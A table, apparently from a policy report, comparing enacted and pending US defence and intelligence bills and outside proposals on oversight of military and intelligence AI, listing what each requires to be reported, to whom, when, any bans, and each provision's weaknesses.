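| 2026 defence act, Section 1061 (in force) | Waivers of the autonomous weapons policy | Defence committees | Up to 30 days after a waiver | None | Leaves out AI that only advises people |
| 2026 defence act, Section 1533 (in force) | Progress in assessing AI models | Defence committees | Within 30 days of each milestone; assessments by January 2028 | None | Slow, and may miss systems with few users |
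| S. 4615, Section 702 (pending) | AI tools and workflows in lethal targeting | Intelligence committees | Once, within 180 days | None | The director reviews agencies under the director's supervision |
| S. 4615, Section 703 (pending) | Agents' identities and access; logs if the director requires them | The director and the agencies | Review within a year | A temporary ban on outside agents using intelligence data | The director decides what to log |
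| S. 4615, Section 705 (pending) | Planned new uses of AI | Intelligence committees | Every 180 days | None | A use can begin between reports |
| S. 4615, Section 706 (pending) | Labels on AI outputs | Anyone who handles the data | With the output | None, but a label may prompt an official to act | May not cover military commands |
| House intelligence bill (pending) | Evidence of fraud, waste and mismanagement | Intelligence community inspector general | During an investigation | None | The new powers suit crimes better than errors |
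| House defence bill's incident reporting (pending) | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | The Pentagon | After an incident | None known | Committees may have to ask for the results |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill (proposed) | Vendors' security, incidents and model behaviour | The Pentagon | 72 hours or seven days, and every 90 days | None known | Vendors may not see classified use |
| Gillibrand's own bill (proposed) | High-consequence uses and AI incidents | Armed services committees; vendors report to the Pentagon first | 15 days before a new category of use; seven days after the Pentagon learns of an incident | Yes, for some autonomous weapons | The president's veto |
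| Forethought's proposals (no bill text) | Full logs, automatic flags, whistleblowers' accounts and audits | Oversight bodies, Congress and the GAO | Flags at once, audits later | None | False alarms, and limits on access to intelligence |
| O'Keefe's plan (no bill text) | Designs, test results and planned uses | Congress and its technical office | Before deployment | Yes, in the areas that Congress designates | Gridlock, and getting the ban enacted |
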